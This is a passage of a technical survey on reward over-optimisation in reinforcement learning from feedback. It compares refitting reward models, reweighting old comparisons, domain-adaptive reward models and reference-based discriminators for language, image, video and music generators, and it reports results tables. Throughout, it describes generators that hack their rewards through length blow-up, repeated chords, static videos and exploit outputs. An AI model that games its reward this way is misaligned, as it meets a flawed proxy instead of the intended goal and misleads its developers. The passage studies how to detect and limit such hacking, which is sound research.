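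The original generator was the most reliable starting point for each round. Generators that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had new labels each time. Interpolation improved steadily each round but did not catch up with restarting, and the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover with it.

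In the worked example, the generator jumped from C to B as soon as the scores changed, but a real generator has to produce B before the optimiser can reinforce it. Long training makes the outputs less varied. Wolf and colleagues measured this as falling entropy and blamed it for the failure to recover. When a generator writes nearly the same thing every time, PPO has few alternatives to reward, and annotators have little to compare because both outputs in a pair may contain the same exploit.

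Restarting discards the previous round's generator training, so each round can go only as far as one run of PPO takes it. Wolf and colleagues suspect that interpolation could eventually match or overtake restarting, and interpolation did improve considerably with the 160-million-parameter reward model. Meta's team takes an intermediate approach. It starts from the Llama 3.1 checkpoint, but the training data include responses that recent models wrote and the reward model scored highly, which can carry earlier gains into the new version.

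### How far the rounds converge

With pooled labels and restarts, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed in every round, but only slightly after about the third. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds whichever options the researchers chose.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which matter most in optimisation. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. The two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, and fastest in the first. This measure doesn't compare the scores of individual outputs, so two reward models could get the same result on it even if they give high scores to different outputs.

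One might hope that further rounds would close the gap. The relevant theory comes from work on *performative prediction*, which studies predictive models that change the data they later see. A reward model with parameters $\theta^\dagger$ is *performatively stable* if

$$\theta^\dagger = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\theta^\dagger)}\big[\ell(\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\mathcal{D}(\theta^\dagger)$ is the data produced by a generator trained on that reward model. Train the generator, label its outputs, refit the reward model, and the same reward model comes back.

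Repeated refitting converges quickly to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some curvature everywhere, and if small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that the second condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different generator. Their own settings illustrate this. Because of the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ in the best generator's probabilities, a lead of one thousandth of a point with $\lambda = 0.0001$ multiplies the odds between two outputs by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. PPO stops well short of that optimum, but the sensitivity is extreme. A stronger KL penalty would reduce it. (Deep networks don't have strongly convex losses either.)

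A stable reward model could still be wrong. The average covers only the generator's outputs, so retraining would never correct the score of an underrated answer that the generator never produces.

Wolf and colleagues justify their small generator by citing Gao and colleagues' result on generator size. That result came from a single round of training, so it provides little evidence about whether a larger generator recovers more easily from a bad round or finds new exploits faster than 1,000 labels can correct them.

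The labels also came from a simulated judge, so they contained no human mistakes. If a more capable generator produces persuasive wrong answers, human labellers may reward them in further rounds.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Collecting new labels in every round is expensive, so some methods try to refine the reward model without them. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original comparisons but change the weight of each one, as they did in their toy problem.

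A comparison matters more if the current generator is likely to produce the two outputs in it. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the generator that produced the original pairs and $\pi$ the current one. Each pair gets the weight

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and the reward model minimises the weighted loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old pairs}}\big[-\,w\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

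Suppose the current generator is twice as likely as the original to write one response in a pair and three times as likely to write the other. The pair's weight is $2 \times 3 = 6$. If it is half as likely to write one response in a second pair and a third as likely to write the other, that pair's weight is 1/6, so the first pair counts 36 times as much. The probability of the annotator's choice cancels out of the formula because it depends only on the two responses, not on which generator wrote them.

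With unlimited data, the weighted average over old pairs equals the ordinary average over pairs drawn from the current generator and labelled by annotators. This requires the original generator to give every output some probability, which language models do.

With limited data, a few pairs can dominate the refit. If the current generator makes every token 10% more likely than the original did, a 100-token response contributes a factor of $1.1^{100}$, about 14,000. A pair of such responses has a weight equal to the product of their factors, about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues proved a bound on the refitted reward model's excess loss that contains a term proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, where $W$ is the largest possible weight and $N$ is the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, keeping that term the same requires four times as many comparisons.

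For language models they therefore flattened the weights in two ways. They replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probability, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. No pair can then weigh more than $10^{0.001}$, or 1.0023, and a pair that the current generator is $e^{100}$ times less likely to produce than the old one still keeps about 90% of its weight. The researchers compare an exponent of this kind to averaging the probability ratios token by token, but their weights were flatter than that, since such an average corresponds to an exponent near 0.01 for responses of 106 tokens, the length in their chatbot task.

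The method still beat standard training on summarising Reddit posts and answering short AlpacaFarm instructions, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The table gives the share of responses that the judge scored above a reference answer.

| Task and generator | Fixed reward model | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
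| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows report single runs, so the chatbot gains of three or four points could be partly noise. The largest gain, on Pythia 2.8B, is over a weak baseline, since direct preference optimisation reached 64.8% there. That method trains the generator on the pairs without a reward model.

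When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the summary win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with two refits. In a single longer run with the gold judge, a third refit brought the 1B model to 74.4% and a fourth to 74.9%, so the gains flatten here too. Two refits added 19% to the training time, most of which is spent generating text.

It is uncertain how much of this comes from the weights, because the method also changes the KL penalty. After each refit, it measures divergence from the latest generator instead of the original one. The reasoning is that the penalty should keep the generator where the reward model is accurate, and refitting moves that region. When Ackermann and colleagues made only this change and kept the old reward model, the win rate in one run on the 1B model rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method with two refits. About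 two-thirds of the gain therefore required no change to the reward model. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

The remaining four points come from a single run. They could be due to the weights, or to a newly trained reward model making somewhat different errors from the old one, so that the exploits the generator had learned would stop working. Refitting with all weights equal would separate these explanations, but the published comparisons don't include it. They do include exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, and the win rates (70.0% to 74.3%) show no trend. If the weights mattered much, a thirtyfold change in the exponent should have had a clearer effect.

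Even perfect weights cannot make up for comparisons that were never collected. In the worked example, annotators had compared only A with B, so reweighting those pairs gives no information about C. Once a generator has drifted far, its outputs are unlike any in the old comparisons, and this is when the reward model most needs correcting.

### Learning from current outputs without labels

Other methods do train the reward model on the generator's current outputs, but try to do so without having anyone judge them. One option is to generate the preference labels automatically, as Lang, Huang and Li (2024) did in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. Ackermann and colleagues built their own version of this method for comparison. For each prompt, it samples ten responses and groups those that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, it labels a response from that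 group as preferred and a response from another group as rejected.

The results were worse than with a fixed reward model in three of the four settings tested. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the win rate averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for the fixed reward model, and varied widely between seeds. Agreement among samples can indicate a correct answer, but it can also mean that the generator has settled on an exploit. In that case the largest group consists of samples that use the exploit, and the invented labels raise the exploit's score further.

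Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adapt the reward model without inventing labels for the new responses. Their method, DIAL, borrows from domain adaptation, which studies how to apply a model trained on labelled data to a different kind of data without labels. The reward model contains a language model that turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. A small network called the critic learns to distinguish the embeddings of old, labelled responses from those of current, unlabelled ones. The language model is trained to make the two sets indistinguishable, while the part that produces the score keeps fitting the old comparisons. Wu and Choudhury hoped that the features separating good responses from bad ones among the old outputs would then also separate them among the new ones.

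They support this with a bound. Let $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ be the reward model's error rates on the old and new responses, and let $K$ limit how fast its score can change between similar inputs. Then

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

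Most of their experiments test transfer between datasets, such as from English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese, where average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. One experiment used the method inside a training loop. They trained Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous (such as how to "kill" a Python process) and to refuse harmful ones. After each of 20 epochs of PPO, they sampled its responses and adapted the reward model to them. Over three seeds, true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and ended higher on held-out prompts. The training set had only 227 prompts, and the task was a choice between complying and refusing, which leaves far less room for exploits than open-ended writing.

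DIAL can also match the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury describe a reward model trained to pick the vegetable out of a list of fruits and then adapted to lists of vegetables containing one fruit. The model could align fruits with vegetables and keep scoring by the rule "not a fruit", which now always gives the wrong answer.

A similar mistake can occur with reward hacking. Half of the responses in the old comparisons are preferred and half are rejected. If the current generator produces almost nothing but an exploit, making its outputs indistinguishable from that mixture would place about half of them among the preferred responses. Establishing whether the outputs have become worse requires a judgement from outside the loop, because the critic can detect only that they have changed.

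## Retraining the reward model to prefer reference examples

Reference examples can supply that outside judgement without new human labels in every round. Developers collect outputs that they assume to be good, pair each one with a new generator output for the same prompt, and retrain the reward model to score the reference higher. The label depends only on where each output came from, so an extra round takes computing time but no annotation.

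The labels are right as long as the references are better than the generator's outputs. This is usually a safe assumption early in training, or once the generator has settled on an exploit. As the generator improves, more labels become wrong, and the reward model may learn to recognise the references by features that have nothing to do with quality.

### Golden answers for a chatbot

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* applied the idea to language models, with answers from GPT-4 as the references. Its objective is

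$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The generator $\pi$ is trained to raise its average score, while the reward model $r$ is trained to score the golden answers as far above the generator's as possible. The reward model could widen this gap without limit by multiplying all its scores by a large number, so the preferences it predicts must stay close to those of human annotators. A second constraint limits the generator's KL divergence from its starting point.

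In practice the reward model minimises a sum of two Bradley-Terry losses,

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{golden} \succ \text{generated}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(\text{human comparisons}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the human data. The researchers had 20,000 prompts with both human comparisons and golden answers, and another 66,000 on which to train the generator. For each of those they sampled four responses, scored them, and trained the generator on the scores in one of three ways. Rejection sampling imitates the best response, RRHF also uses the ranking of the others, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs. The table gives the average score from a separate reward model, trained on more human data, for a 7-billion-parameter generator that started at 1.27.

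| Generator training | Reward model without golden answers | Reward model with golden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| RRHF | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| DPO | 2.45 | 2.63 |

Golden answers helped every time, but these runs lasted only one round. The reward model had learned from the starting generator's samples and stayed fixed while the generator trained. The table therefore shows the value of golden answers as extra training data but provides little evidence about alternation.

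Only rejection sampling, the weakest of the three methods, ran for three rounds. Its lead over the same method with a fixed reward model widened each round. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 66.7% to 67.1% and then 67.6%, although the standard error with about 4,700 test pairs is 0.7 points. Each round trained a new reward model from the base network. Continuing to train the previous round's reward model instead produced the best generator in the second round but did not improve it in the third, when the reward model's predicted probabilities were far less reliable.

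Fine-tuning the generator directly on the golden answers gave a score of 2.31, well above rejection sampling, the weakest member of the three-way alternation, and about level with RRHF. DPO scored higher, but it did so even without golden answers. The results therefore don't support a general claim that golden answers are more useful for training the reward model than for training the generator.

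### Does the generator still exploit an estimate?

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that the generator in this scheme still maximises an estimated reward, and so still over-optimises. Their own method considers a range of plausible reward models and trains the generator against the one that gives its outputs the lowest reward.

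The objection is correct for any single round, as Meta's experience with Version 12 of its chat model suggests. But refinement limits how long an exploit keeps working, because the exploit's outputs soon appear in the retraining data with references ranked above them. Whether this is enough depends on how far the generator moves between refinements, which three rounds of rejection sampling hardly test. (Zhang and colleagues' method also uses reference responses, as a baseline that keeps it from becoming too pessimistic.)

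Later experiments test this more directly by keeping the references fixed and varying only whether the reward model continues to learn. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts as references for smaller open models. Their reward model is a discriminator that starts as a copy of the generator with an added scoring layer and learns through the Bradley-Terry loss to rank GPT-5-Chat's answers higher. When the researchers trained the discriminator for two epochs and then froze it, the generator began reward hacking after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, though the researchers still chose their final checkpoints partly by whether response length was acceptable.

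*FAIL* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) made a similar comparison for images, fine-tuning FLUX, an open image generator, using 13,000 references from a Gemini image model, one per prompt. On UniGenBench, which tests how well images follow prompts, FLUX scored 51.8 before training and 58.2 after supervised fine-tuning on the references. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained once reached 59.8 after 50 steps but fell to 58.0 by step 400. With a discriminator that kept learning, the score at step 400 was 62.2.

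A second version of the method, which treats the discriminator's output as a plain number instead of passing its gradients to the generator, scored higher still, at 64.8, but collapsed after about 450 steps even though its discriminator was still learning. Refinement delays over-optimisation in these experiments but does not rule out other kinds of failure.

Ma and colleagues also used online DPO to train the generator directly on the assumption that references are better. This method always treats the reference as the winner, so it penalises even excellent generated images. It scored 62.8, and the researchers attribute the second version's two-point lead partly to these "false negatives". Their discriminator learns from the same one-sided labels, but it has to generalise from them and can give a high score to a generated image that resembles the references.

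### Reference images for PickScore

Mao and colleagues applied the scheme to PickScore, a reward model with a known bias. PickScore learned from people's choices between images, and it tends to favour oversaturated colours. It also gives low scores to many high-quality images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) with GRPO, comparing 16 images for each prompt. The references are eight images per prompt from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator.

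When the generated images outscore the references on average, the reward model trains to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ref}}\big[\log R_\phi(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{gen}}\big[\log\big(1-R_\phi(x)\big)\big]$$

where $R_\phi(x)$ plays the role of the probability that image $x$ is a reference. This is the discriminator's loss from the original GAN. Unlike *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, it contains no human comparisons to stop the reward model from forgetting what people prefer. Instead, Mao and colleagues retrain only the last two layers of PickScore's vision network, at a low learning rate, and leave the rest as human preferences shaped it.

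They compared the result with Flow-GRPO, which trains the same generator on a fixed reward. SD3 started with a PickScore of 21.70, which Flow-GRPO raised to 22.82 and the adversarial version to 22.78. The adversarial version kept 96% of Flow-GRPO's gain, so it didn't avoid reward hacking simply by optimising less. Human judges preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons of image quality.

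### A classifier on frozen features

In the other main variant, Mao and colleagues do without a preference model altogether. They start with DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without human labels, and freeze it. For each image it produces one list of features describing the whole picture and another for each small patch. A lightweight classifier $h$ scores both kinds, and the reward is

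$$R(x) = 0.7\,h(f_{\text{global}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S} h(f_j)$$

where $S$ is a random selection of $n$ patches. The global part covers content and composition, and the patches cover texture and detail. Choosing the patches at random encourages the classifier to use different parts of the image.

The classifier learns through a hinge loss, which for one reference and one generated image is

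$$\max\big(0,\,1-h(f^{\text{ref}})\big) + \max\big(0,\,1+h(f^{\text{gen}})\big).$$

A reference that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, while one that scores 1.5 adds nothing. Once references score above 1 and generated images below −1, the loss is zero and training stops pushing their scores further apart. Mao and colleagues apply this loss to the global features and the patches separately, then combine the two.

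Freezing the features matters because a discriminator can use almost any difference to separate two sets of images. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares several discriminators as rewards for image generators. One trained from scratch told real images from generated ones with 95% accuracy but gave the worst results, while a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features worked much better. High accuracy is a poor sign of a useful reward because the classifier may rely on differences that people can't see or don't care about. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which uses human-written text as references, takes similar precautions. Its discriminator receives only selected features of each response, and the generated answers it trains on have all passed a correctness check.

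### What the human judges preferred

Mao and colleagues asked experts to choose the better of two images on aesthetics, quality (including freedom from distortions) and match to the prompt. Their headline figures of 70.0% and 72.4% come from different variants and opponents.

| Adversarial version | Compared with | Judged on | Share preferring the adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Fixed PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
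| PickScore | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINO classifier | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO classifier | Fixed DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO classifier | Fixed DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO classifier | Fixed PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

The paper reports 12 experts, 100 prompts for each reward setting and 12,000 judgements in total. Mao and colleagues' supplement instead describes three experts for each of 100 questions, or 300 annotations. If the 100 prompts are the independent unit, a share of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the preference is real but its size is uncertain. More votes per prompt wouldn't narrow the margin much, and the experts also agreed on criteria beforehand and settled inconsistent answers afterwards.

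Judges liked the aesthetics of the adversarial PickScore version better than those of SD3, the generator it started from, but its image quality was worse. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of PickScore's bias survives retraining. This may be because PickScore's frozen layers represent distortions poorly, which would give the two retrained layers little information for detecting them. Hong and colleagues found that HPS, a related preference model, was close to chance at spotting such faults. The DINO variant improved on SD3 in all three respects.

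When the reward was text accuracy in the image, as read by a program, judges preferred the new method's aesthetics to Flow-GRPO's 85.3% of the time, and both methods scored 0.91 on text accuracy. This reward is a fixed rule that can't be retrained. Mao and colleagues added a score for similarity to a reference image, so the result supports the use of references but is not evidence for or against alternation.

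### How much of the gain is imitation

Qwen-Image is a better generator than SD3, and a discriminator rewards resemblance to Qwen-Image's images. The gains could therefore come mostly from copying a stronger model rather than from correcting the reward. Mao and colleagues' own demonstrations show that references strongly influence the generator. Given anime or science-fiction pictures as references, the DINO variant moved SD3 towards those styles. Just 200 references were enough to raise its DINO similarity to reference images from 0.592 to 0.621, the same as with the full set.

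To test whether copying the references was enough, they fine-tuned SD3 on them directly. Judges preferred the DINO variant to this supervised version more than 70% of the time for both aesthetics and quality. The supervised version's PickScore was 21.60, slightly below SD3's own. Copying Qwen-Image evidently doesn't raise PickScore, so the gain must come from optimising it. Imitation could still explain the improvement in quality over the fixed reward.

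Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning is not a good way to imitate, at least for image generators of this kind, which makes the supervised comparison less convincing. They first improved a generator with a discriminator's reward, then fine-tuned a copy of the original generator on the improved one's outputs. After more than 900,000 steps and 50 million images, the copy still fell well short of the improved generator. An adversarial method can therefore beat supervised fine-tuning just by imitating the same references more effectively.

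The same pattern appears in text. Chi and colleagues' supervised models shared more short word sequences with the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, than their adversarial ones did, but GPT-4o scored them lower. The adversarial method apparently copied the answers' broader qualities and less of their wording. Its largest student, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 52.1 against the teacher's 51.7, while supervised training reached 50.6. The small lead over the teacher means little, because the researchers picked the checkpoint by its GPT-4o score. The follow-up *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the discriminator's reward as a means of transferring the teacher's behaviour.

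Beltran-Velez and colleagues ran a better test, with references that don't come from a stronger model. They used photographs from ImageNet, on which their four generators had originally trained. Training with the discriminator's reward improved all four generators' scores on four models of human preference that weren't used in training. References can therefore help without a stronger generator to supply them, although real photographs are still better than the generators' pictures. The discriminator was trained once and then frozen, so these experiments don't test whether alternating its updates with the generator's helps.

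Their theory also shows when such a reward asks for exact imitation. The best discriminator's score, as a logarithm of odds, is $\log(p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{base}})$, where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the starting generator's distribution. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, the best generator is then

$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

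With $\lambda = 1$, the starting distribution cancels and the generator matches the reference distribution. With a weaker penalty, it overshoots, exaggerating the ways the references differ from its starting output. At $\lambda = 0.1$, if a kind of image is twice as common among the references as in the starting generator's output, its weight is multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Some overshoot helped in practice, and coefficients between 0.1 and 0.2 gave the best results, but at 0.025 the generator overfitted to the discriminator and collapsed. Continuing to train the discriminator should counter this, because it would lower the score of any kind of image the generator began to overproduce.

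Imitation isn't a fault if the references are what the developers want, but Ma and colleagues warn that their method will also reproduce any bias or harmful content in them. The method also can't supply abilities that the generator lacks. Their version of FLUX improved at drawing legible text, from 32.2 to 52.9 on that part of UniGenBench, but remained far behind Qwen-Image's 76.1.

### Real videos as references

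*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is another test with real references, this time in video. Models that animate a still image often lose motion during supervised fine-tuning, producing sharper pictures that hardly move. *SHIFT* tries to prevent this with discriminators that evaluate only motion.

The first discriminator uses a quantity from the study of optical flow, the apparent movement of points between frames. If $I$ is a pixel's brightness and $\mathbf{u}$ its estimated velocity, the residual is

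$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I$$

The residual is zero when every point keeps its brightness as it moves. Rewarding small residuals directly would invite reward hacking, since a still picture also has a residual of zero. Ye and colleagues got blurry, static videos when they tried it, so they trained a discriminator to recognise the nonzero residuals typical of real videos. A second discriminator scores the paths of 1,024 randomly chosen points through the whole clip.

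The two sides alternate. The discriminators train on real clips against the generator's latest videos. The generator then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,e(\tilde{x}) + e(x)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the generator's squared error in predicting the noise added to a video, and the generator is more likely to produce videos with lower error. The first term makes a generated video $\tilde{x}$ more likely if its score is above the batch average and less likely if it is below. The advantage $A$ is the score minus that average. The second term is ordinary supervised training on a real video $x$, which keeps the generator close to the references.

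For Stable Video Diffusion, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, the results on the benchmark VBench were as follows.

| Method | Appearance | Motion | Overall | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.68 | 85.89 | 84.41 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.07 | 76.09 | 82.08 | 1× |
| Flow-GRPO | 83.61 | 86.67 | 84.63 | 19.35× |
| SHIFT | 83.69 | 86.70 | 84.69 | 2.46× |

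Supervised fine-tuning on real videos made motion much worse, so SHIFT's benefit can't come from the real clips alone. But the benefit is small, at 0.28 points overall. On Wan2.2, a model with 5 billion parameters, it was 0.13. A separate vision-language reward model scored SHIFT's Wan2.2 videos almost the same as the starting model's (3.571 against 3.566). It scored the supervised version's videos higher, at 3.752, despite their loss of motion.

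The case for retraining is stronger in longer runs. Ye and colleagues compared the full method, which retrains the discriminators, with a version that kept them fixed. After seven epochs the overall scores were nearly equal, at 84.75 and 84.76, though the fixed version had more motion and worse appearance. Two epochs later the fixed version had fallen to 81.90 while its reward was still rising, and the retrained version had stayed between 84.6 and 84.8. A developer who knew to stop after the seventh epoch would not have improved the overall score by retraining.

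## Adding a learned realism score to a fixed reward

Developers can also leave the task reward as it is and train a separate discriminator alongside it. The generator then optimises both a fixed score for how well an output does the task and a changing score for how closely the output resembles the reference examples. Because the two models are separate, retraining the discriminator can't damage the task reward. Mao and colleagues instead turned PickScore itself into the discriminator.

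The task reward and the discriminator penalise different failures. An exploit that earns a high task reward usually looks unlike the references, so the discriminator gives it a low score. An output that resembles the references but doesn't match the prompt gets a low task reward. A second fixed reward would offer some of the same protection, but it would not adapt to outputs that exploit both rewards. When Hong and colleagues combined two fixed rewards, distorted images persisted.

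### How the two scores combine

The simplest combination is a sum,

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{task}}(x,y) + w\,\big[-\log(1-D(y))\big]$$

where $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that $y$ is a reference and $w$ sets the weight of realism. The bracket is 0.11 when $D = 0.1$, 0.69 when $D = 0.5$ and 2.30 when $D = 0.9$.

With the best possible discriminator, the bracket becomes $\log(1 + p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{gen}})$. An output scores 1.10 if the generator produces it half as often as it occurs among the references, and 0.10 if the generator produces it ten times as often. Overuse therefore lowers an output's score even if a single copy would look normal. *Right in the Right Way* shows that the average of this score over the generator's outputs is $\log 2 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,m)$, where $m$ is the even mixture of the two distributions. This average is highest when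 the generator matches the references exactly.

The weight on the realism score matters a lot. In the worked example, outputs A, B and C have fixed rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true quality of 1, 2 and 0. Suppose that half the references are A and half are B, and that the discriminator is always optimal and keeps rejecting C even when the generator no longer produces it. Without a KL penalty, the loop can settle only where all the outputs the generator still produces have the same total reward.

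| Generator's reward | A | B | C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Realism only | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Sum, $w = 1$ | 8% | 29% | 63% | 0.66 |
| Sum, $w = 2$ | 28% | 72% | 0% | 1.72 |

With $w = 1$, the exploit, C, remains. It scores zero for realism but still gets 3 points from the task reward, and A and B can match that total only while they are rare. Doubling $w$ eliminates C, and the result is better than pure imitation because the task reward still favours B over A.

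### Chords for a live melody

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, applied the sum to a model that accompanies a musician in real time. At each sixteenth note, the generator chooses a chord $y_t$ using only the melody $x$ and chords that came before:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x_{<t},\, y_{<t})$$

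The generator has to anticipate the current melody note as well as later ones. Supervised training on finished songs prepares it poorly for this, because the songs contain few mistakes and the generator isn't trained to recover from its own. In reinforcement learning, the generator accompanies melodies from the training data and receives one reward for the whole piece.

The task reward averages the scores of several frozen models. Some measure how closely the chords match the melody in a shared embedding space, and others estimate whether a melody and a chord sequence belong together or were paired at random. Written rules subtract points for faults such as long silences or playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

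Training on this reward led the generator to rely on a few simple chords that harmonise with almost anything. One musician said of ReaLchords, an earlier system of this kind, that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". The repetition rule does little to prevent this, because a generator can obey it by alternating between two chords.

Wu and colleagues added the realism score with the same weight as the task reward and the rules. They retrained the discriminator during the run, using a two-phase schedule to keep it from getting too far ahead of the generator. Its positive examples were chord sequences from the datasets, and its negative examples were the generator's latest output. A single two-chord song is not unusual, but a generator that plays one for every melody produces far more of them than the datasets contain.

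The discriminator received the chords without the melody. When Wu and colleagues gave it both, harmony on the test melodies fell from 0.497 to 0.467 and diversity from 26.6 to 23.5. They suspect that the discriminator had begun to memorise particular melody-chord pairs. Without the melody, however, the discriminator can't detect chords that don't fit it, so only the task reward can discourage them.

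Harmony here is the proportion of time the melody note belongs to the chord being played. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct patterns in a set of outputs. The unseen melodies come from Wikifonia, a dataset the researchers did not use to train the chord generator.

| System | Harmony, test | Diversity, test | Harmony, unseen | Diversity, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
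| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| New method without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| New method | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original chords from the datasets | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The version without the discriminator keeps everything else, including the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output, so the difference between the third and fourth rows shows the discriminator's effect. The discriminator brought diversity back to roughly the level of the original songs. The supervised model's even higher diversity is no advantage, because its chords often clash with the melody. When Wu and colleagues replaced PPO with a variant of GRPO, the discriminator again raised diversity, from 16.9 to 26.6 on the test melodies.

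The gain in harmony is less certain than the gain in diversity. Over three training runs, the full method averaged 0.497 for harmony on the test melodies, with a standard deviation of 0.017, against 0.477 without the discriminator. It also used slightly fuller chords, averaging 3.18 different notes instead of 3.00, which makes a chord more likely to contain the melody note by chance. The diversity gain was about three times the variation between runs on the test set, and several times that variation on the unseen melodies.

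### Playing with a partner

A recorded melody doesn't respond to the chords, so Wu and colleagues also trained a second model to improvise melodies alongside the generator. With this partner, the purely supervised model did best, with a harmony of 0.650 and a diversity of 18.1. The full method scored 0.648 and 12.9. Without the discriminator, it scored 0.540 and 5.7.

The researchers attribute the exception to the partner's training, which had taught it to adapt to the chords it heard. A chord model playing with such a partner rarely needs to recover from a mismatch, which is the skill supervised training fails to teach.

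The advantage did not hold when people played with the models. Twelve experienced musicians each played with the supervised model, ReaLchords and the new method, without knowing which was which. They played a set melody, improvised through a change of key, and improvised again while watching the upcoming chords. The supervised model now scored lowest of the three on harmony (0.448, against 0.467 for the new method), but still highest on diversity.

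The musicians gave the new method the highest average ratings for how well its harmony fitted, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. But the musicians did not try the version without the discriminator, and the discriminator was not the only difference from ReaLchords, which also had no bonus for varied output and trained on only one of the three datasets. The ratings therefore support the method as a whole, and the evidence for the discriminator itself comes from the simulations.

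### A frozen preference model for images

Ma and colleagues tested the combination on FLUX with both versions of their method, using HPSv3, a version of the HPS preference model, as the frozen reward. They added the two losses in the version that passes gradients to the generator. In the version that uses plain scores, they put the scores on a common scale before adding them.

DPG-Bench, like UniGenBench, tests prompt-following, and UnifiedReward is a separate reward model that took no part in training.

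| Training | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.306 |
| Gradients: discriminator only | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.394 |
| Gradients: HPSv3 only | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 | 3.425 |
| Gradients: both | 60.88 | 84.49 | 12.94 | 3.483 |
| Scores: discriminator only | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 | 3.444 |
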